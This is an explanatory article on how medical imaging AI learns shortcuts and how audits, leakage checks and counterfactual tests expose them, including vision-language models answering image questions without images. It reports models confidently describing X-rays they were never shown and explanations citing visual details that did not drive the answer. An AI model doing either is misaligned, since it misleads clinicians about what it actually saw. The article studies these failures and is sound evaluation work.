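The drain labels for the controls are also doubtful. They came from another network, which marked a drain in 46% of the controls. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five unusual images and found a visible drain in three that the network had labelled "no drain". Five hand-picked images cannot give an error rate, but label errors like these make an audit less reliable.

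The researchers also measured classifiers' confidence at 17 depths of the network. Confidence diverged in the late layers, where an earlier study had found that small, localised artificial shortcuts appear. But it diverged mostly between images with and without pneumothorax, as it would in any working classifier. Earlier work by Sourget and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence that newer models share the problem. In that study, all six models of MedCLIP's type did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

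### Predicting a nonsense target

Auditors who don't know which cue to suspect can train a network to predict something an image could not plausibly show. Hill, Koback and Schilling did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study. Their networks "predicted" whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, calls the accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language doctors use about AI, calls it moderate.

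A network can easily reach moderate accuracy without any medical information. Suppose a study has two clinics of equal size, and 30% of patients at one and 50% at the other avoid beer. A network that recognises only the clinic would have an AUROC of 0.60. The researchers found that their own networks relied on differences in X-ray equipment and on clinical site markers, and could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

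The nonsense target therefore works as a control experiment. If a network can predict beer drinking from a set of knee X-rays, a similar score for a new disease marker in the same images is poor evidence that the marker exists. However, diet may vary with sex and body weight, which affect how a knee looks, so the score may not come entirely from differences in equipment and sites. The result also does not prove that a network trained to detect arthritis would use the same cues.

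Removing the misleading cues helped only marginally, and Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from using one cue would learn another that it had not used before. A developer who removes a known shortcut therefore needs to repeat the audit on the retrained model.

### Scoring a dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, looks for possible shortcuts in the data themselves. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe it in a preprint, and ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports its publication in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The method gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the image's original height, two scores:

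- **Utility** measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is the mutual information between the two, which is the uncertainty about the diagnosis minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.
- **Detectability** measures how much of the attribute a network can recover from the image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, apply it to images held out from training, and calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

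Both scores are adjusted for chance, and 1 means complete information. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both are high.

Skin cancer is more common in older people, so a network could guess a patient's age partly by recognising cancer. When the disease affects the image, the researchers train separate predictors of the attribute for each diagnosis, so that the detectability score reflects traces of the attribute rather than signs of the disease.

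Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 magnified photographs of skin lesions, which they divided into benign and malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
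| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe how the image was collected, not the patient. They were detectable even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit. The pixels evidently kept traces of the original size, which probably reflects the camera or the clinic.

Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. Suppose two clinics each supply half the images, and 63% of the images from one and 37% from the other are malignant. The clinic then has a utility of about 0.05, and a model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUROC of 0.63.

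Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much harm such a cue could do. They added an artificial mark to training images and varied how closely it followed the diagnosis. They then tested the models on images where the mark followed the diagnosis as before, and on images where it appeared on every benign lesion and no malignant one. For marks as informative as the year or image size, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test. This is close to the largest drop such a cue could cause, because it assumes that a network can detect the cue perfectly and that the cue's link with the disease reverses completely. New cameras at a clinic would be more likely to remove the link than to reverse it.

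The method's predecessor, *Data AUDIT* (2023), also used planted marks. Across hundreds of trained models, it reliably identified marks that were almost invisible to people. This is good evidence that the scoring works when the attribute is recorded, but it does not show whether a particular diagnostic model uses the year or the camera in ISIC 2019. Drenkow and colleagues present their rankings as hypotheses to test on models.

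Skin colour has a utility of zero, so it can't serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis in this collection. A collection could still contain too few patients with dark skin to show whether a model works for them, and neither of the two scores measures this underrepresentation.

### Ink and rulers on skin photographs

Some shortcuts in skin images come from clinical routine. Clinicians often draw on the skin around a lesion they intend to remove, so ink can appear more often around suspicious lesions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate these markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images that contained them. The article does not make clear whether this is a relative increase. If a model falsely flagged 15% of harmless lesions without ink, a relative increase of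 40% would raise the figure to 21%, while an increase of 40 percentage points would raise it to 55%. Either increase would lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

Rulers cause a similar problem. ICT Health gives the example of skin images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic treated mainly patients at high risk of skin cancer and often placed a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. A model trained on these images could learn that rulers and a certain image quality indicate cancer, and then do badly on smartphone photographs, which have neither.

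The ISIC 2019 audit had no column for ink or rulers, so it could not rank them, but it could still have found them indirectly. If one clinic uses rulers and a different make of camera from the others, image size partly identifies the clinic, and so partly predicts whether a ruler is present. An auditor who sees a high score for image size should therefore look at the pictures from each source before concluding that the camera is the only problem.

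### Copied images and shared patients in brain MRI

Public benchmarks add another risk because many teams reuse them without checking where the images came from. Research on classifying brain tumours relies heavily on one collection from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The collection merges three older ones and sorts MRI images into three tumour types and "no tumour". Papers that use such data routinely report accuracies above 98%.

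In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) compared every test image with every training image and counted a pair as copies if their pixel correlation was at least 0.98. By this measure, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set. Brain scans all look broadly alike, so the choice of detection method affects the count. A common duplicate finder, which reduces each image to a short code, flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where the pixel comparison found no copies.

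Even after duplicate images are removed, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. One of the three older collections contains 3,064 images from only 233 people, and neighbouring slices through one tumour contain nearly the same information. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 test images to that collection, and 192 of them (95.5%) came from patients who also appeared in the training images. They could not check the other test images, which have no patient identifiers.

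Even a second dataset may not be independent. The researchers found that 82.9% of the images in SARTAJ, another of the three older collections, were also in the Kaggle collection. A team that trains a model on the Kaggle images and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ is therefore mostly testing the model on images used to train it.

### How far the scores move

Asare (2026) audited a newer release of the Kaggle collection in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* and removed shared patients as well as copies. The table compares the two audits. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged across classes.

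| Audit | Change to the test set | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues, best of nine networks | Near-copies removed | 0.950 balanced accuracy | 0.950 |
| Vangala and colleagues, weakest network | Near-copies removed | 0.589 balanced accuracy | 0.622 |
| Asare, six networks | Near-copies and known shared patients removed | 94.5% to 95.6% accuracy | 90.3% to 91.7% |
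| Asare, same six networks | Replaced by outside images, without copies | 94.5% to 95.6% accuracy | 77.6% to 95.0% |

Vangala and colleagues found that leaked images did not inflate their scores. Their networks trained only briefly, on images that software kept altering slightly, which may have stopped the networks from memorising individual images. But the training and test sets still shared patients and sources after the copies were removed, so the stable scores do not show that the benchmark is sound.

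In Asare's audit, the most accurate network made 71 errors on the full test set, 67 of them on the 773 images that remained after cleaning. It classified 99.5% of the removed images correctly. This could be because it had seen the same patients in training, or because of where the images came from. Removing shared patients took out nearly all the test images traced to the collection with identifiers, on which every network was at least 98% accurate. That left a larger share of images from SARTAJ, on which accuracy was between 78% and 87%. The curator of the Kaggle collection has warned that some SARTAJ labels are wrong, so mislabeled images may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

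Testing on outside images affected the choice of network more than the typical score. Asare used a dataset described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 4,266 of its 5,941 images (71.8%) were near-copies of Kaggle images. On the remaining 1,675, 12 of the 15 differences between pairs of networks were statistically significant, compared with none on the original test set. The network that scored best on the tuning data came last on these images, with accuracy 17.8 points lower than on the original test set. A change of hospital could cause such a drop without any leakage, but a team that chose its network by the benchmark would have had no warning of it.

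### Classes from different sources

In the Kaggle collection, an image's source is also a strong clue to its diagnosis. Asare traced 391 of the 400 "no tumour" test images to a single older collection, while the tumour images came mostly from elsewhere. Vangala and colleagues measured the strength of this clue by training a simple classifier only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network reached 0.989, and two widely used ones reached 0.965 and 0.967.

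The networks receive only resized pixels, so they could not have used the file properties themselves. They could have used differences between sources that remain in the pixels, such as sharpness or contrast. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a network recognises tumours or image sources.

Asare's networks did not depend much on the background. Blacking out the background lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, while blacking out the brain lowered it to between 25.8% and 40.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This makes a shortcut based only on the background unlikely, but does not rule out cues to an image's source inside the brain region.

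Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found no near-copies of test images in the training set of a public collection of children's chest X-rays. File properties alone predicted pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 on held-out parts of the training images, but only 0.496, or chance, on the official test images, where the cue is absent.

Teams that pool all the images and divide them again at random put the cue back into their test set. One study that did this reported an accuracy of 0.988. Vangala and colleagues tested a network on the official test set and measured an accuracy of 0.858, where always answering "pneumonia" would score 0.625. The two studies used different models, so the random split may explain only part of the gap. The official test set also has a problem. A classifier could tell its normal X-rays from those in the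 training set with an AUROC of 0.898, and the published records do not explain why.

### Shortcuts that nobody recorded

The most serious objection to audits is that they find only shortcuts that someone suspected or recorded. For example, auditors could split the NIH images by whether the patient had a chest drain because people had labelled the drains. Similarly, G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes in a dataset's records.

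Some audits don't require anyone to name a suspected shortcut first. Software methods called GEORGE and Domino group images by the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image, and look for groups with many errors. A person still has to work out what the images in each group share. Other checks, such as file-property classifiers and nonsense targets, can show that a dataset contains a cue, though they may not identify it.

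Running many shortcut detectors at once can cause false alarms. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 methods in one software package and tried 12 of them on artificial embeddings. Three methods reported a shortcut every time in data that had none. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. But only five methods detected a weak planted shortcut, which shifted some of the embedding values by 0.2 standard deviations between groups, so the same rule would miss it. The package also needs recorded attributes, such as age or sex, so agreement between its methods does not help detect a cue that nobody recorded.

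### What heat maps can show

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, can highlight a cue that nobody suspected, but they show which parts of an image influence a network's output, not which features it uses there. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up parts of medical images, found that a network for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, could focus on the correct region but might still rely on the wrong feature within it. The scores on the masked eye images showed no sign of a shortcut either, although the same test found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays.

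The maps can also disagree with one another. Asare compared them with tumour outlines drawn by experts on 165 test images, where the tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average. The best combination of network and mapping method put its brightest point inside the tumour in only 25.5% of images. For one network, a common mapping method placed about half as much highlighting on the tumour as chance would, while another placed 2.65 times as much as chance. Both methods were applied to the same images, so at least one of these maps poorly reflects how the network reaches its answer.

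Defenders of heat maps can argue that a map only needs to suggest a feature to test, as one did before DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers. Swapping markers and modifying chest X-rays with the tool *RoentMod* both test a model by changing an image and checking how the prediction changes. Such an edit can show that a feature affects the output, which a heat map alone cannot.

### Cues that are also risk factors

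An attribute can be both a shortcut and a real risk factor. Age had a utility of 0.035 in the skin images, and skin cancer is more common in older people, so a model that raised its cancer estimate for ageing skin would often be right. When Drenkow and colleagues audited intensive-care records, ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were highly detectable. These are signs of severe illness, but like a chest drain, they also reflect a decision a doctor has already made. G-AUDIT cannot separate the two roles, and its developers leave that judgement to medical experts.

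To inform the judgement, experts can also score the model only among patients who share the attribute. If a skin model still separates malignant from benign lesions among people of the same age, it provides information beyond age. For a drain or a scanner, the same test measures how well the model performs when the cue can't help it, so it suits this question better than it suited the search for a drain shortcut in MedCLIP. Even a cue accepted as a risk factor can stop being useful at a particular clinic. For example, a model that owes much of its score to age will lose that advantage where nearly all the patients are over 70.

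## Image benchmarks that can be answered without the image

Most of the models described so far take an image and return a score for a disease. General-purpose vision-language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, take an image and a written question and answer in words. For these models, a shortcut (a feature that predicts the right answer without being the sign of disease) can also be in the text.

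Developers often test such models on multiple-choice benchmarks. A typical item has one or more images, text ranging from a full patient history to just the question "What is the diagnosis?", and four or five possible answers. The score is the percentage of items the model gets right, and random guessing would score about 20% to 25%.

### Why teaching cases are not a sample of patients

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six of these benchmarks, which contain 7,706 questions in total. The sources include the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, the Clinical Challenge of the medical journal *JAMA*, and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank.

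Editors choose cases for their teaching value, so rare diseases and striking images tend to be over-represented. Questions that ask which of five diseases an image shows include no healthy patients, so they can't measure false alarms. They also always include the right diagnosis among the options, while a doctor in a clinic has no such list. A score on these questions therefore doesn't estimate performance in any clinic, even if the model reads every image properly.

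Scores are much lower when only a completely correct diagnosis counts. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting fully diagnosed 30.9% of 679 radiology cases, and Gemini 3 Pro fully diagnosed 21.5%. GPT-5 scores about 81% on the NEJM questions. Those cases are different, so the format explains only part of the gap.

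A test on real patients is still unrepresentative if the researchers pick unusual ones. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 difficult real cases, and the systems passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%). A clinic's ordinary cases would probably be easier.

### Removing the image

A model that needs the image should score much lower without it. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without images on 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions. They repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the six models, omitting DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with images.

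| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | Same 175, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

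When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell 13.3 points on the NEJM questions but only 3.7 on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. Two benchmark scores above 80% can therefore measure quite different abilities.

On the 175 image-dependent questions, guessing would get about 35 right, but GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing an image. GPT-4o got 6 right (3.4%) because it often declined to answer. Declining is the sensible response when the image is missing, but it is scored as an error, which puts GPT-4o last.

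These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but slightly newer models behaved similarly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average.

That ratio overstates the problem because it ignores guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would score 50% on it, which is 71% of the score of a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly with the images.

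Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that they never supplied, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most benchmark categories when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of the questions that can be answered without the image.

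### Shuffling the options, replacing them and swapping the image

To find out how models guessed correctly without images, Gu and colleagues first shuffled the answer options of the 175 image-dependent questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, o3's from 37.7% to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%, while o4-mini's did not change. The researchers conclude that models partly rely on the position of an answer. The evidence is weak, because GPT-5's drop amounts to ten questions, and its score with images rose by eight questions after the same shuffle, which the researchers attribute largely to chance.

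Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. The researchers replaced one to four of them with options from unrelated questions and kept the right answer.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With images, the questions became easier because unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out. Without images, GPT-5 dropped to exactly chance, so its earlier above-chance accuracy must have come from the original options. It may have learned the published question during training or inferred which of several related diseases a quiz would most likely feature, but the test can't separate these explanations.

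In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest choice without an image. GPT-5's text-only score rose to 42.9%, and three of the other four models also improved. A model that never picks "Unknown" chooses among four options instead of five, so its guesses are right more often.

In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models relied on learned pairs of images and answers. But GPT-5 evidently used the new image in many cases, since it would have repeated its first answers and scored at most 17% if it had ignored the images. The researchers also accept that the new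 images may have been harder to interpret, so the fall is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Three routes around the image

Wang and colleagues describe three ways to reach the right answer without reading the medical image as intended:

- **The options.** The right answer may be longer or more specific than the others. It was the longest option in 35.3% of questions, against the 22.1% expected by chance.
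- **The question text together with the options.** The patient's history may point to one of the diagnoses.
- **Marks in the image.** An arrow may point at the lesion, or a printed label may name the disease.

To measure the first route, they trained a small language model on about 485,000 sets of answer options, with no questions or images. It answered 38.1% of 3,743 held-out questions correctly, compared with 22.1% expected by chance. On the MedThinkVQA benchmark, it scored 57.8%, compared with 20% by chance. The model was also given the name of each question's source, so the wording of the options may not fully explain why it beat chance.

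A second guesser received the question as well as the options and scored 53.75%, again without any image. Its scores ranged from 34.4% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of specialist exam questions, to 87.8% on AMBOSS.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

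The guessers show that a benchmark can be exploited, but they don't show that commercial models exploit it. Wang and colleagues therefore gave existing models four versions of the same questions. The table gives the average result for 13 setups of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the result for GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested.

| What the model received | Open models | GPT-5.4 |
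|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |

The image adds 11.7 points to GPT-5.4's score if the model already has the question, but 20.2 points if it has only the options. The text and the image often point to the same diagnosis, so whichever the model receives second adds less. A small drop after removing the image therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image.

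The researchers also edited questions to test whether particular cues mattered. In 306 questions where the right answer was the longest, they lengthened one or two wrong options. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model setups, but by only 1.8 points for GPT-5.4, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 had written the edits, which makes its result less reliable.

Marks in the image had less effect. Removing arrows and similar annotations from 200 images lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.05 points and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.6 points. Printed text revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65 cases, and a medical device did so in 9 confirmed cases.

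### Why filtered benchmarks need care

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question from three benchmarks that at least one of three models had answered correctly with no image. Of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, 514 remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

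The filter itself causes part of this fall. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so even a benchmark with no textual clues would lose about half its questions. The filter also keeps questions whose text misleads the models, which would explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

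Wang and colleagues combined filtering with repairs and kept 1,000 of 4,432 questions. The models they tested on these scored 5.2% with the text and options, 12.3% with the options alone and 26.6% with the text, options and image. Removing clues should bring a text-only score down to chance, which is 20% to 26% for these sources, so a score of 5.2% suggests that the text of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer. They also classified 70 errors on the set and attributed 29 to faults in the questions or data. The set is useful for finding weaknesses, but 26.6% is not an estimate of how well models read images.

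### Erasing the lesion

Removing the whole image is a crude test, since a model can detect that the image is missing. A counterfactual test changes only the sign of disease and checks whether the answer also changes. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on nine commercial models from 2026, using colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images.

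The test had 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion. Software filled in the lesion to match the tissue around it, and the researchers asked the same yes-or-no question as before, such as whether there was a polyp. As a control, the software filled in a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion visible. A model that only reacts to signs of editing would change its answer in both cases.

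Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model does not report the lesion minus that share for the control images. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a model that is always right. The last row of the table shows a small model the researchers trained for this task.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased images where it still reported the lesion | Evidence sensitivity gap |
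|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |

All nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion, so an ordinary accuracy test would have hidden the differences between them.

When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one, none of the nine models reported a lesion, and all of them asked for a better image. The instructions listed that request as a possible answer, so the result may not show progress since the models that Asadi and colleagues tested. Because the current models do react to a missing image, their errors on images with the lesion erased must come from something in the remaining picture, such as the surrounding tissue, traces of the edit or leftover parts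 of the lesion.

Incompletely erased lesions explain some of the errors. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and reported the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The models therefore probably do report findings that are no longer visible, but the best evidence comes from 20 images, and more radiologists have yet to finish reading them.

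Vague questions also inflated the figures. In colonoscopy, the models reported 52.4% of erased polyps when asked about any abnormality, but 26.9% when asked about a polyp. An image without the polyp may still show another abnormality.

### Training models to use the image

Rewarding a model only for right answers can teach it to rely more on the text. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 400 questions. Training on image questions, with a reward for correct answers, raised the model's score from 56.5% to 58.8% with images and from 34.5% to 54.8% without them.

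A model's explanations can hide that its answers don't depend on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained in the same way described visual details in 64% to 83% of its answers, depending on the benchmark. In 31% to 55% of its answers, it described visual details even though the answer stayed the same when the researchers changed the image.

Zafar and colleagues trained a model called CORAL with a different reward. They paired each image with a similar one that had a different right answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when they swapped the images. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and the share of questions the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%.

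CORAL did worse than the original model on another measure, giving the same answer to the real and the scrambled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. The reward may be too easy to earn, because any change of answer earns it, even a change to a wrong one. Some training questions also came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to other data.

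Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B directly on erased, control and lesion-free images. It did very well on edited images from the collections used in training, as the table shows, but less well elsewhere:

- On images from four new collections, it was right on only 47.6% of those with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.
- On 100 new chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, it answered "absent" every time. Its first stage of training had included only four images of that condition.
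- On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without from the same video, its gap was 0.243, exactly the same as before training. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.466.

The researchers then added unedited images to the training data. On 116 pairs of frames from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the new version scored 0.612, against 0.302 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon. Its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. Training on edited images had mainly improved answers about edited images, and the model needed real examples with and without disease to improve on real images.

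### When using the text is good medicine

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that doctors use the text too. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough is right to think pneumonia more likely. Wang and colleagues accept this and treat age, sex and even a chest tube as legitimate evidence in some questions. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

The reply is convincing for most JAMA questions, where a good doctor could also reach the diagnosis from the history. It does not justify a model's use of answer length as a clue, because doctors do not choose from five listed answers when they diagnose real patients. It also doesn't explain the results on the 175 NEJM questions, whose text held no clues, or a model's description of an X-ray it was never given.

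Even legitimate use of the text changes what the score means. A hospital that wants help reading scans already has the patient's history. In the case of GPT-5.4, the relevant figure is closer to the 11.7 points that the image added than to the total of 73.3%. A fair test would separate four things:

1. **What the history predicts.** The model answers from the text alone, without options, and doctors do the same for comparison.
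2. **What the options give away.** The test asks for a free answer, or its authors rewrite the options until a trained guesser does no better than chance.
3. **What the image adds.** The model answers the same questions with the image, and the gain over the history counts as its image-reading score.
4. **Whether the answer follows the finding.** The text stays the same while the image changes between one with the disease and one without, preferably unedited images from the same patient.

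Such a test should also report refusals separately from errors. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* and found that the model refused 8% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions it was given and 41.5% of those from PathVQA, a set of microscopy questions. On the questions it answered, it matched or beat GPT-5 on all four image benchmarks, which is another reason to treat the 2025 scores as out of date. But because refusals were left out, the two models' scores cover different questions, so a fair comparison would also score both models on the questions that both answered.

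## Reviews of published studies and regulatory files

The experiments and audits described so far each examined a few models or datasets, often ones the researchers had reason to distrust. Reviews cover many more. Some count how many published studies tested a model on outside data and record how its score changed. Others count how many of the documents that regulators publish about products on sale give the details a hospital would need to compare the test patients with its own.

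### The 2022 review of 86 algorithms

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that had tested deep learning models for diagnosis on external data. They compared the external and internal scores of the 86 algorithms in these studies. Of the 86, 70 (81%) scored lower on external data. The score fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

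Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full spread of changes in AUROC as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of algorithms:

| Change on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 either way | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets. If an external set has 50 cases and 50 controls and the model's true AUROC is 0.85, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. But chance should produce about as many rises as falls, and the review found 42 falls of at least 0.05 and only 4 rises of that size. The tendency to do worse on external data is therefore real, although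 the change measured for any one algorithm may be due to chance.

The four rises do not necessarily reflect better performance. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Yu and colleagues warned that an external score can be "misleadingly high" if the outside images are unusually clear or contain text or markers that give away the diagnosis. The study with the largest rise took its external data from a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. External scores could also be inflated for some of the 40 algorithms whose scores barely moved, so the 81% does not separate fragile models from sound ones.

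Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that was significantly associated with the size of the fall in performance, including the size of the development dataset and the number of hospitals that supplied it. This is weak evidence that these things don't matter, because the 86 algorithms covered many diseases and body parts, leaving few of each kind to compare.

### Later reviews of external performance

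A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller falls in performance but included only six studies. The reviewers looked for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans both internally and externally. They screened 318 records and rejected 211 for lacking external validation, although their search terms specified external or multicentre studies.

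The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. This appears to be based on the four studies that report an AUROC for both tests, with falls of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. Specificity sometimes changed far more. A model that detects neck fractures on CT had a sensitivity of 85% internally and 86% among older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That study had only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. A specificity of 70% measured on 50 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which still excludes 94%.

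The review states that external performance was consistently lower, but specificity rose in two of the six studies. It also lists one model as detecting prostate cancer on scans of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat, which must be a mistake. Its individual examples are therefore more useful than its summary figures. The most informative example is a model for multiple sclerosis on brain MRI, which had an external AUROC of 0.933 when its developers added computer-generated lesions to the training images, compared with 0.836 without them.

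Suleman and colleagues also suggest that training on data from several hospitals reduces the fall in performance. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the larger 2022 review, and six studies are too few to resolve the disagreement.

External test results can differ widely even for one disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) reviews models that use brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. In its table of external tests, an MRI model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India, while a voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. The review classes the MRI result as "retained", but the table does not give enough information to rule out a shared shortcut or easier cases.

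### How many studies test on outside data

External testing used to be rare. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*, describes a Korean review that found 6% of radiology AI studies had tested on external data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, included 535 articles, and 77 of them (14%) reported external validation.

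Recent counts vary by field:

- *Artificial intelligence in spine care* (2026) reports external validation in 53% of its studies, often with lower scores than in internal tests.
- *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Tongue Cancer* (2025) found it in 1 of 13 studies.
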